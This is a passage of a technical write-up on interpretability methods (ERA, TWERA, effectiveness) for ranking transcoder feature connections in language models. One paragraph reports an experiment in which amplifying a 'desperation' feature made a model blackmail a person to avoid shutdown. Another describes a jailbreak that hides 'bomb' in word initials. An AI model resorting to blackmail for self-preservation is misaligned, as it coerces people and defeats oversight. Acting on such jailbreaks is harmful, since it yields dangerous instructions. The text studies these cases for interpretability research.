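A coactivation statistic is also an estimate from a limited sample. Ameisen and colleagues counted coactivations on about 150 million tokens, and many pairs of features had a count of zero. Suppose that the tokens are independent and that a pair coactivates on a share $p$ of all tokens. The probability of a zero count in $N$ tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the usual upper limit with 95% confidence:

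$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{150{,}000{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

A pair with a zero count could therefore still coactivate on up to 2 in every 100 million tokens.

That is a low rate, but unrelated features in a large transcoder should coactivate even more rarely. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, 88 of 10 million features are active on an average token, so an average feature is active on 8.8 tokens in a million. Two independent features with this frequency would be expected to coactivate about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens:

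$$150{,}000{,}000 \times (8.8 \times 10^{-6})^2 \approx 0.012$$

About 99% of such pairs would have a count of zero even though nothing prevents the two features from activating together. Each pair would coactivate on average once in about 13 billion tokens, and the team trained this transcoder on only about 3 billion.

The size of the transcoder makes a big difference here. The smallest one for the 18-layer model had 300,000 features, and the number active per token stayed roughly the same across sizes. An average independent pair in that transcoder would be expected to coactivate about 13 times, so a zero would be good evidence that the features avoid each other. Ameisen and colleagues do not say which transcoder they used for the count. It also matters how often the sampled features are active:

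| Each feature is active on | Expected coactivations if independent | Chance of a zero count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 150 | practically none |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 0.015 | 99% |

A zero coactivation count is stronger evidence that the source matters little to the target when the target is active on many tokens. An average target in the largest transcoder is active on about 1,320 of the 150 million tokens sampled. If the source is inactive on all of them, it is probably active on no more than 0.23% of the target's tokens beyond the sample, so it can't be one of the target's regular inputs at the same position. If the target is active on only three tokens in the sample, the same limit is 63%, so a zero count rules out very little.

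TWERA values can also be misleading when the coactivation count is above zero. If a target is active on only one token in the corpus, its incoming TWERA values are the attributions on that token. Every feature active there is weighted as though it were always active with the target. This happened with the rare target in the earlier comparison of ERA and TWERA, whose value of 2.0 came from a single token. With $n$ coactivations, the relative error of the estimate is at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 10% for 100 coactivations. Sorting millions of sources by TWERA also favours those whose values are too high by chance.

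Real tokens are not independent, so a zero count is weaker evidence. A text about cricket may activate the same two features dozens of times, while thousands of other texts never activate them together. This clustering concentrates the coactivations in fewer texts without changing their expected number, so a sample is more likely to miss them all. In the extreme case, a text of 1,000 tokens would give no more information than one independent token. The 150 million tokens would then amount to 150,000 observations, and the upper limit would rise from 2 in 100 million to 2 in 100,000.

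The true loss of information is probably much smaller. Ameisen and colleagues shuffled their training data token by token. They do not describe how they drew their sample of 150 million tokens, but if they drew it at random from 3 billion shuffled ones, it included only about 50 tokens from each text of 1,000 tokens and covered many more texts than a sample of whole texts would.

### Should a global description depend on data?

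Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that TWERA is sensitive to the dataset and less reliable as a purely weight-based method, because its values often differ greatly from the raw weights. Their conclusion is partly true by definition, since TWERA contains a data statistic. But a large difference from the raw weights doesn't show that the values would change much on another corpus, because a large correction could still be nearly the same on any ordinary collection of text.

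Golimblevskaia and colleagues also accept some dependence on data in their own work. Their method, CircuitLens, describes context-dependent features by tracing which inputs activated them on sample texts. They ran it on 24 million and on 2.3 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. The larger dataset gave the best descriptions, though those from the smaller one were competitive. The difference may not be due to dataset size alone, because the team sampled only the strongest activations from the larger dataset but the full range from the smaller one.

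The reasoning of Ameisen and colleagues suggests that a description should leave out any connection the model never uses on real text, because that connection is not part of the behaviour to be explained. Anthropic likewise says that TWERA is meant to rank connections by their effects on text like the corpus, so its dependence on the corpus is intentional. But Ameisen and colleagues also say they want global weights to capture the network's behaviour "across all possible contexts", and no corpus contains all of those.

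Rare inputs are one difficulty. Suppose two features coactivate on one token in a billion. A sample of 150 million independent tokens has an 86% chance of missing every coactivation, yet a model that processes a trillion tokens will use the connection about 1,000 times. The reply is correct in principle, but we can't tell from the sample which connections are unused. Collecting more text on which the target feature is active would help.

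More data of the same kind does not help with inputs unlike the corpus. Source A in the ten-token example has a virtual weight of 2.0 but a TWERA of zero, because it is never active with the target. If a new kind of text gives A an activation of 3 on one of the target's tokens, A adds 6 to the target's pre-activation. An experimenter can produce the same situation by changing A directly. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, or to values far above their usual range, in their interventions. Predicting the direct effect of such a change requires the raw virtual weight.

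Although TWERA is an average over a corpus, it can still help to explain behaviour that should be very rare in ordinary text. Anthropic tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 with a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features had top targets by TWERA that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to be about discussing it. Amplifying that feature, but none of the others, made the model blackmail the person. This is only one case, and Anthropic did not check whether the raw virtual weights would have pointed to the same feature.

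Adversarial examples are a more serious problem for the reply, because an attacker can search for combinations of features that ordinary text never produces. Suppose a target has a threshold of 4, and 100 sources each have a virtual weight of 0.1 to it. On ordinary text, only a few of these sources are active at once, and none is ever active together with the target, so all 100 connections have a TWERA of zero. An input that gives every source an activation of 0.5 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5$ to the target's input and could activate it. A description based on TWERA would omit all the connections responsible for the attack.

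It is unclear how often real attacks work this way, and Olah and colleagues do not test the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. They suggest separating real weights from interference weights so that researchers can restore the interference weights when they are relevant. That seems better than deleting connections with a TWERA of zero. The reply justifies omitting those connections when describing what the model does on a given kind of text, but not when describing what it could do on any input.

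### A test with two corpora

No published experiment seems to recompute TWERA for the same features on two different corpora. The closest check is in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which estimates the weights' effectiveness on one set of texts, removes the least effective ones, and measures the loss on separate text from the same corpus. This tests for sampling error but not for the effect of a different mix of text.

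A direct test would use the same model and transcoder on two corpora, such as web pages and conversations. Two samples of the same kind of text also give slightly different rankings, so the researcher would split the web corpus into halves to measure that difference. The split should keep each text whole, since tokens from the same text are not independent. The researcher would then compute the incoming TWERA values of about 1,000 target features, some common and some rare, on each half and on the conversations.

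Suppose the two halves of the web corpus share 17 of a target's top 20 inputs on average. If web pages and conversations also share about 17, the objection matters little in practice for these corpora. If they share only 6, the ranking depends strongly on the kind of text, and anyone publishing a list of connections should name the corpus used. For a fair comparison, each sample should contain about the same number of tokens on which the target is active. Otherwise, a target that is rare in conversations would seem to have different inputs there just because the estimate is noisier. With the 10-million-feature transcoder, the coactivation totals for all three samples would take up a manageable 120 gigabytes.

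Agreement between corpora would not be enough to show that TWERA is right, because raw virtual weights are the same on every corpus and some of them are still misleading. The researcher would also need to test which list of sources best predicts the inputs that matter on a third corpus, such as computer code. One could remove each listed source on the new text and measure how much the target's activation changes, comparing lists sorted by TWERA, by raw virtual weight and by coactivation alone. If TWERA from web pages predicted the effects on code better than the other two, its dependence on the original corpus would be a much smaller concern.

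## Connections that prevent coactivation

More text would not correct every misleading zero, because some connections themselves prevent their two features from coactivating. A source with a strong negative weight to a target can keep the target inactive on every token where both would otherwise be active. When this happens, the recorded activations contain no coactivation, so ERA and TWERA are zero, as they are for a connection that the model never uses.

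Weaker inhibition does get a negative score. Suppose a dataset has ten tokens, and the source has an activation of 1 on four of them. The target's other inputs add up to 2, 4, 6 and 8 on those four tokens. On the other six, the source is inactive and the target's activations add up to 20. The target has a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5. The last column shows how much the weight changes the target's average activation over all ten tokens.

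| Virtual weight | Target's activation on the four tokens | ERA | TWERA | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | −0.4 | −0.44 | −0.4 |
| −3 | 0, 1, 3, 5 | −0.9 | −0.93 | −1.1 |
| −5 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | −1.0 | −0.83 | −1.6 |
| −7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.7 | −0.33 | −1.9 |
| −9 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

The actual change grows with the magnitude of the weight, but both scores eventually shrink back to zero. TWERA ranks a weight of −7 below one of −1, although the weight of −7 has almost five times the effect.

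For this reason, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, the large negative weights between features that never coactivated in the 18-layer model can't be counted as unused. But interference would also show large negative weights and a coactivation count of zero. In the two-group toy model of Olah and colleagues, features that never occurred together developed large negative weights because the lack of coactivation made those weights harmless. In a working inhibitory connection, the weight causes the lack of coactivation.

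### Known entities and "can't answer" features

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depends on this kind of suppression. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model's response was an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A system trained to continue text naturally guesses, and later training as an assistant discourages this.

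In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features receive input from features active on almost any chat prompt, which suggests that they are on by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this input.

When the team asked about Michael Jordan instead, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Michael Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibited the "can't answer" features, each of which was now either inactive or less active than before.

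Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening on the features. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the "can't answer" features weakened and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

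The circuit may also explain a hallucination that arose without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known deep learning paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than on the Jordan prompt. Strongly inhibiting them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it could not confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" features was active, and activating them made the model invent a paper.

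Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' original activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. *Do I Know This Entity?* provides independent evidence that recognition plays a causal role. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, and steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about known entities or invent attributes of unknown ones. This doesn't test the inhibitory connections between individual features.

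If a "known answer" feature completely suppresses a "can't answer" feature every time the two would have been active together, their TWERA is zero. If the suppression is only partial, as it was for some features on the Jordan prompt, their TWERA is negative but understates the effect. Some of the inhibition may also pass through attention heads, which TWERA leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues used TWERA elsewhere in the same paper to find what activates a general "harmful request" feature. Its inputs often represented specific kinds of harm, which is sensible. But a feature that always kept the "harmful request" feature inactive would not have appeared among these inputs, and someone studying why a model fails to refuse might care most about such a feature.

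### Why the suppressed feature is missing from the graph

An ordinary attribution graph also misses these connections, because it leaves out inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues rely on this to reduce tens of millions of features to a manageable number. Later work does the same, including *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* and the graphs of up to 100,000 active features in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. For the Jordan prompt, such a graph can show how the model arrived at "Basketball". It can't show why the model didn't apologise, because it omits any "can't answer" feature that the circuit has fully suppressed.

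Adding all the inactive features to the graph would not be enough, because every edge out of an inactive feature is zero and pruning would remove these features again. A researcher has to choose an inactive feature in advance and compute the edges into it to see which inputs hold it below its threshold. Lindsey and colleagues could do this for the Jordan prompt because they had already found the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt.

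### Comparing the target with and without the weight

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* avoids the selection effect by asking what the target's activation would have been without the weight. If $s$ is the source's activation, $w$ the weight, $f_{\text{pre}}$ the target's pre-activation and $f$ its activation, the effect of the weight on one token is

$$\Delta f = f - \text{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - sw)$$

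Suppose the target has a pre-activation of −1 and a threshold of 0.5, and the source contributes $sw = -3$. The target is inactive. Without the weight, its pre-activation would be $-1 - (-3) = 2$, above the threshold, so its activation would be 2. The weight's effect is therefore $0 - 2 = -2$. An attribution that counts only tokens with an active target gives 0.

The two methods also differ for some positive weights, as these examples with the same threshold show:

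| | $f_{\text{pre}}$ | $sw$ | Activation with the weight | Activation without it | $\Delta f$ | Attribution if active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition silences the target | −1 | −3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Inhibition weakens the target | 2 | −3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| Target would be inactive anyway | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excitation activates the target | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +3 |

In the last row, the ordinary attribution is too large because part of the source's contribution only raises the pre-activation from −2 to 0. The third row shows that the comparison gives a strong negative weight a high score only if the target has enough other input to become active once the weight is removed.

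Averaging $\Delta f$ over a dataset gives a corrected version of ERA. The "actual change" column in the ten-token example lists this average, which is −2.0 instead of 0 for a weight of −9. TWERA is harder to correct because it weights each token by the target's activation. Even with $\Delta f$ in place of the ordinary attribution, tokens on which the source silences the target would still have a weight of zero. One could instead weight each token by the activation the target would have had without the source.

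In the one-layer model, the team used $\Delta f$ to estimate the effectiveness of weights that target features. The negative weights from other whitespace tokens to the newline feature described earlier were among the most effective by this estimate, which fits their role in keeping the feature inactive.

The main drawback is that this calculation, unlike ERA and TWERA, does not split into a virtual weight and a statistic. The weight is inside the JumpReLU, so its effect depends on the target's pre-activation on each token. The team therefore had to evaluate the pairs token by token. They needed only the pairs with an active source, since removing a weight from an inactive source changes nothing. On the direct path into the features, each position has two active inputs, one for the token and one for its position. With 4,096 features, that makes 8,192 comparisons per position, although there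 are about 21 million weights of this type.

The comparison would take far more computation for the 10-million-feature transcoder of the 18-layer model. An average token has 88 active features, and each could be suppressing almost any feature in a later layer, so there are up to 880 million pairs to check, compared with at most 3,828 for TWERA.

Checking only a shortlist of suspicious negative weights would take much less computation. An average source feature is active on about 1,320 of 150 million tokens, so testing one weight takes about 1,320 comparisons. This would show whether the large negative weights in the 18-layer model ever keep their targets from activating, but not whether doing so is useful.

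Removing one weight at a time can still miss inhibition when several sources are each strong enough to keep the target inactive on their own. Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 2 and two sources each contribute −3, so the pre-activation is −4. Without either one of the sources it would be −1, so the target would stay inactive and both weights would score zero. Without both, the target would have an activation of 2. This could easily matter in the "can't answer" circuit, where groups of features with similar roles provide the inhibition.

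### Contrasting prompts and single ablations

Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of prompts, as in the Batkin and Jordan experiment, and examining features active on at least one prompt in each pair. This requires little computation, and it can find a target feature even when any one of several inhibitors is enough to suppress it, because the second prompt may lack all of them. It also detects suppression through attention or intermediate features, since the researcher observes the whole model's response to a different text.

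The drawback is that the researcher has to choose the second prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that familiarity with a name mattered, so they chose a familiar name and an unfamiliar one. A suppressed feature that stays inactive on both prompts remains hidden, and a feature's activation can also differ between prompts for reasons other than inhibition. The "can't answer" features, for example, received extra input from the "unknown name" features on the Batkin prompt. To separate this extra input from the inhibition on the Jordan prompt, the researcher still has to look at the edges into the "can't answer" features.

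In another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, refusal features seemed to stay inactive at first for lack of excitation. The prompt was a request for bomb-making instructions, with the word "bomb" hidden in the initials of four words. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before it refused. The attribution graphs for its first words showed mostly copying and grammar, and did not explain why the refusal features had stayed inactive.

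Comparison with a direct request suggested that the model had not yet combined "bomb" with the request to make one. The team activated a "make a bomb" feature on the word "BOMB", at ten times the activation it reached later in the reply. This activated "harmful request" features and enabled the model to refuse immediately. Searching only for inhibitors would not have revealed this explanation.

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that needs no second prompt. A researcher would remove active features one at a time and look for inactive features that then become active, which they describe as "one ablation away". They do not report trying this. On a 20-token prompt with 88 active features per token, it would take up to 1,760 runs of the model, with a check of all the inactive features after each run.

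Such a search could reveal indirect suppression, which removing a single virtual weight does not. But removing a source also removes all its other effects, so a newly active feature may not be one that the source inhibits directly. The search could also produce a very long list. If removing a source activated just one in 10,000 inactive features, the list would include about 1,000 features from the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, and many of them might be unrelated to the model's answer.

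Single ablations also fail when either of two inhibitors is enough to keep a feature inactive. Testing every pair among 88 active features would take 3,828 ablations at each token, and testing every group of three would take 109,736. A researcher can narrow the search with a contrasting prompt, starting by ablating together all the inhibitors active on one prompt but not the other.

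## Tests against effects on the output and the loss

ERA and TWERA can make a list of connections look more sensible, but the list may still leave out connections the model relies on. Setting a connection to zero is a stricter test. If the connection matters, the model's output should change, and if it is useful, the loss should rise. Researchers have run this test on toy models and on one very small language model, where it is practical to measure these effects directly.

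### Four ways to sort a toy model's weights

Olah and colleagues used their more complicated toy model, whose 16,384 virtual weights are few enough to remove one at a time. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, and as interference otherwise. They then tested how well four measures that take less compute identify the real weights: the raw weight, ERA, TWERA and how often the source and target are active together.

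A common way to judge a sorted list is to take its top entries and compute their precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected weights that are real, and recall is the share of all real weights that the selection includes. Olah and colleagues doubt that recall is what matters, because some real weights are far more important than others. They prefer "loss gain", which is the sum of the loss effects of the selected weights. Suppose removing one real weight raises the loss by 0.1, and removing any of nine others raises it by 0.001:

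| Selection | Precision | Recall | Share of the total loss gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one important weight | 100% | 10% | 92% |
| The nine minor weights | 100% | 90% | 8% |

Judged by recall, the nine minor weights are the better selection, although they account for very little of the circuit's effect.

Olah and colleagues plot their results as curves and do not say in the text which of the four measures is best. They call the results for loss gain "much more promising" than those for recall, which suggests that the measures find most of the important weights and mainly miss minor ones. But loss gain adds up the effects of separate removals, and the pentagon example showed that such sums can be wrong when weights cancel out. A selection with a high loss gain may therefore still perform badly when all the other weights are removed.

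### A replication with gradient-based scores

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment. For each measure, they kept the highest-ranked weights, set all the others to zero at once, and recorded the loss as they varied the number of weights kept. Their toy model differs from the original only in that they froze the matrix $W_{down}$ and trained just the matrix and bias that come after it, which they had to do to reproduce the original's behaviour reliably.

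They also added scores that use the loss. One of these, expected gradients, multiplies each weight by the average gradient of the loss with respect to it. The method measures the gradient at random points between a model with all its virtual weights set to zero and the trained model. If the loss is the squared error, and useful weights get positive scores, the score for one weight is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y_j - \hat{y}_j)\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_j > 0)\,x_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

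where $x_i$ is the source's value, $y_j$ is the target's correct output and $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's output for the target at the random point. Apart from the 2 and the choice of random points, this is ERA with one extra factor, the error in the target's output. If the output is too low without the source, a positive contribution from it gets a positive score. If the output is already too high, the same contribution gets a negative score. ERA is identical in both cases, because it measures only how much the source contributes.

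The team's own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns a score for every weight by gradient descent. It repeatedly picks at random how many weights to keep, then adjusts the scores so that the model does well with only that many of the top-ranked weights.

Expected gradients and Matryoshka attribution did much better than the four original measures. A gradient-based score was best at recovering the connections in the intended circuit. All the added methods ranked weights almost perfectly when the task was to find those whose individual removal raises the loss. Matryoshka attribution was best when the team removed many weights together. At some sizes, the weights it selected gave a lower loss than the full trained model because it had left out the harmful weights.

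These results count against using ERA or TWERA to predict effects on the loss when a better score is practical to compute. They are not very surprising, though, since the added methods use the correct outputs, while ERA and TWERA use only activations and weights. The comparison also covers only one type of toy circuit and does not test whether the original measures help a person understand it.

### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

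*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extends these tests to a transformer trained on text. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has 2.9 million parameters, with no biases or normalisation layers. Its training data was about 98 million tokens from a public collection, restricted to documents labelled as English or code. The loss was still falling when training stopped.

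A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP. Adding the transcoder's error back on every token gives the expanded model the same outputs as the original. The model has no normalisation, so every connection between two units is a fixed product of matrices. These connections form six families. There are 5,120 possible inputs, made up of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in a text.

| Connection | Size | Weights (millions) |
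|---|---|---|
| Input to output token, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20.97 |
| Feature to output token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.78 |
| Input to output token, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.89 |
| Pair of inputs in a head's attention score | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.86 |

This description includes the attention heads, so it is more complete than a list of residual-direct weights. It can represent the connections that ERA and TWERA leave out, and it contains the weights that determine where each head attends.

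### Effectiveness

The team scores each weight in two ways. One score, effectiveness, approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities with and without the weight, which is zero when they are identical. It measures how much the weight changes the output, regardless of whether the change is for better or worse.

The formula is simplest for a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of one output token. Removing the weight lowers that logit by $sw$. If the model gives the token a probability of $p$ with the weight in place, the divergence is

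$$sw\,p + \ln\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2 w^2\, p(1-p)$$

The approximation holds for small values of $sw$. Averaging it over the corpus gives

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big]$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the token is almost impossible or almost certain, since a small change to its logit then has little effect on any probability. A small weight to a plausible token can therefore be much more effective than a large weight to an implausible one. For example, if the source has an activation of 1 on every token:

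| Target token | Weight | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.0263 |
| Implausible | 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0020 |

The weight to the plausible token is a quarter of the size but, according to the approximation, about 13 times as effective. The exact divergences are about 0.0244 and 0.0011, a ratio of more than 21, so the approximation understates the difference.

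To test a weight to a feature, the team first compares the feature's activation with and without the weight, as described for inhibitory connections. They then calculate how much this change in activation alters the output probabilities. Even a large change in activation can have little effect on the probabilities if the feature mostly promotes tokens that are very unlikely in that context.

A weight in an attention score acts by moving attention between positions. Suppose a head gives half its attention to one position, and the weight adds 1 to that position's score. Without the weight, the position would get about 27% of the attention. If all positions had the same effect on the output, this shift would change nothing, and the weight would have an effectiveness of zero. The calculation requires simplifications, such as treating repeated uses of a weight in one text as independent, so the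 scores for this family are less exact.

### Helpfulness

A weight can have a large effect on the output and make it worse. Helpfulness, the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed, shows which weights do this. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and its unit is the nat. For a weight to a logit, the rise in loss is

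$$\Delta \ell = \ln\!\big(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\;\mathbb{1}(\text{target is the correct token})$$

Suppose a weight adds 1 to the target's logit, and the target has a probability of 0.3. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats if the target is the correct next token, and lowers it by 0.21 nats if another token is correct. If these values are the same on every token where the source is active, the weight is helpful when the target is correct on more than 21% of those tokens, and harmful when it is correct on fewer.

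Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to find out whether a weight's average effect is positive or negative. The team used 1 billion tokens for each weight in their random samples. With the formula, calculating helpfulness takes little computation for the three families that target logits. It takes a lot for the other families, and the team measured it there only for selected weights.

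Effectiveness takes much less compute to calculate, but it does not depend on which token was correct. Squaring the weight removes its sign, and $p(1-p)$ is just as large for a plausible wrong token as for the right one. Effectiveness can therefore distinguish active connections from unused ones, but not helpful connections from harmful ones.

### "IN", Chinese and French

The team found the misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" while studying how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". After "IN", the model has to predict "E". The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION", but each also gives "E" a fairly high score. The model can therefore predict "E" even though no single path ranks it first. For the same reason, a large virtual weight can have no effect on the prediction when other paths lower the same token's logit.

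The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the largest direct weight from "IN", but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from that token. It is also harmful, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, so the positive term in the formula for $\Delta \ell$ is always zero and the weight can only raise the loss. Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The other top entries are also upper-case continuations that could plausibly follow "IN", and the order is largely the same when sorting by helpfulness.

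For the Chinese-text feature described earlier, sorting makes hardly any difference because its largest weights are already among the most helpful. Its strongest negative weights also make sense, as they suppress tokens such as "European" and "fran".

Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest raw weights are to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective and harmful, and sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list. But the feature's most harmful weights do change the output, so they remain in the upper part of the list, mixed with helpful ones, and filtering out ineffective weights does not remove them.

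Sorting thus helped with "IN", made little difference for Chinese and only partly worked for French. The team chose these examples to illustrate different cases, so they don't show how common each case is. They then sampled 1,111 weights from all six families, oversampling the extremes of the effectiveness ranking, and measured how helpful each weight was. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. At the top, all the weights were helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Raw weight size showed a similar gap in some families but not in others.

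The team's explanation is that training tends to correct harmful weights that have a large effect on the output, but does little to correct those that barely affect it. If so, a very high effectiveness is some evidence that a weight is useful, even though the formula for effectiveness does not use the correct answers.

Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over the training corpus, so these verdicts may not hold for other text. If "utions" often followed "IN" in another corpus, the same weight could be helpful there. Testing a ranking against helpfulness therefore doesn't answer the objection that TWERA depends on its dataset, because helpfulness depends on the dataset too. Helpfulness does at least measure something the model was trained to improve.

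### Removing most of the weights

If effectiveness identifies the weights that matter, it should be possible to remove many of the others without much damage. The team removed weights from the expanded model in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on separate text:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
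| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

For comparison, the complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats on the test text, and assigning every token the same probability would give a loss of 8.32. Removing 85% of the weights therefore reduces the improvement over uniform guessing by only about 1.4%. Removing 99% of them, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the model perform much worse.

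Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level. The same was true within each family, except for negative weights from features to output tokens. This is stronger evidence than a more readable list, because the team ranked the weights on one set of texts, tested the ranking on another, and removed many weights at once. It shows that adding information about the data to virtual weights can greatly improve the choice of connections, at least in this model.

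The expanded model still has far too many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness. If the sample is representative, the model contains about 158 million helpful weights, more than 50 times the number of parameters in the original model. Some of these have effects too small to distinguish from zero, but counting only weights whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero still leaves tens of percent.

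Harmful weights were not much rarer than helpful ones in the sample, at around 40%, but their effects were smaller. The positive helpfulness values in the sample add up to about 13 times the total of the negative ones. The helpful effects are also concentrated in relatively few weights:

| Share of total positive helpfulness kept | Share of weights needed | Weights in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
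| 90% | 2.43% | about 8 million |
| 99% | 13.6% | about 45 million |

Keeping 8 million weights would be more manageable, though that is still nearly three times the number of original parameters. The estimate is based on about 190 of the most helpful weights in the sample, and a researcher would have to measure how helpful every weight in the model is to know which ones to keep.

It also assumes that separate effects add up. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.5, and two weights each add 1 to its logit. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.62 nats, for a sum of 1.24, but removing both raises it by 1.43. Because of interactions like this, a model that keeps 90% of the total helpfulness could perform better or worse than expected. The pruning experiment avoids this problem for effectiveness, because it measures the loss of each pruned model directly, but the team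 did not build a model from the most helpful weights.

The team sees little to gain from a more accurate score. Pruning by effectiveness starts to raise the loss noticeably when tens of percent of the weights remain, which is close to the share of weights that are helpful. They suspect that the main obstacle is the choice of units, since the computation may involve fewer connections when described in terms of parts of speech, for example, than in terms of single tokens. Their view seems reasonable if the goal is to keep nearly all of the model's performance. If losing a tenth of the total helpfulness is acceptable, a better score could still help, because the team's estimate for that case, 2.43% of the weights, is far below the share at which pruning by effectiveness starts to raise the loss noticeably.

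### From effectiveness to ERA and TWERA

The pruning experiment tests effectiveness and raw weight size, not ERA or TWERA. The team describes ERA and TWERA as approximations of effectiveness that assume a large effect inside the model will also reach its output. They consider the measures "quite similar" and advise readers not to give much importance to the switch to effectiveness. They support this with scatter plots of about 27,000 weights, but the text gives no correlation coefficient.

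The similarity is less reassuring than it seems, because the plots compare effectiveness with a modified expected attribution. For weights to features, the modified version compares the target's activation with and without the weight. For weights to output tokens, it replaces ERA's indicator with the gradient of the token's probability. The gradient of a probability with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, so the natural form of this attribution is

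$$w\;\mathbb{E}\big[s\,p(1-p)\big]$$

When the source is an input token, $s$ is 0 or 1, so $s^2 = s$. Effectiveness is then exactly $w/2$ times this attribution, so the two are bound to agree closely.

The original ERA would not have helped with "IN". Its indicator records whether the target is active, but a logit has no threshold for being active. If we count every logit as active, ERA multiplies all the weights from "IN" by the same number, the frequency of "IN" in the corpus, so their order stays the same and "utions" remains first. The improvement came from including the probability of the target token. One could adapt TWERA by using that probability as the target's activation, but the published pruning results don't cover this, which would be another modified measure.

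A one-layer model also contains none of the connections for which Ameisen and colleagues designed TWERA, because all its transcoder features read from the stream at the same point and so cannot write to one another. In a deeper model, a source may strongly affect a middle-layer feature that has little effect on the output, or whose effect later layers largely cancel. ERA and TWERA would still give that connection a high score. Assuming that internal effects reach the output is therefore riskier in a deeper model than in one where every feature writes directly to the logits.

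Using a model without normalisation makes the scores more accurate, but the tests can't measure how much normalisation denominators that vary with context would affect the results.

In larger models, the closest thing to such a test is Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 used TWERA-ranked targets to guess which feature would change an answer. One prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, and three candidate features seemed to represent blue. Their top targets suggested that one was about naming the colour blue, another about colour in general, and the third about red, green and blue as a group. Suppressing the feature for naming blue changed the answer to "red", but suppressing either of the others did not change it.

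But suppressing a feature removes all its connections, so the result doesn't show that the ones with the highest TWERA values caused the effect. Attention-direct paths or lower-ranked connections could have caused it instead. A more direct test would block only the source's contributions to its ten highest-ranked targets.

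## Ways to read or build connections without coactivation weighting

Researchers have also looked for readable connections without multiplying virtual weights by a coactivation statistic. Some keep the raw weights but either study a limited set of features or run the model to check the connections they find. Others train a network to have few connections, or describe the model in units other than transcoder features. Most of these approaches handle interference better than they handle attention and normalisation.

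| Approach | Data needed | Interference | Attention and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
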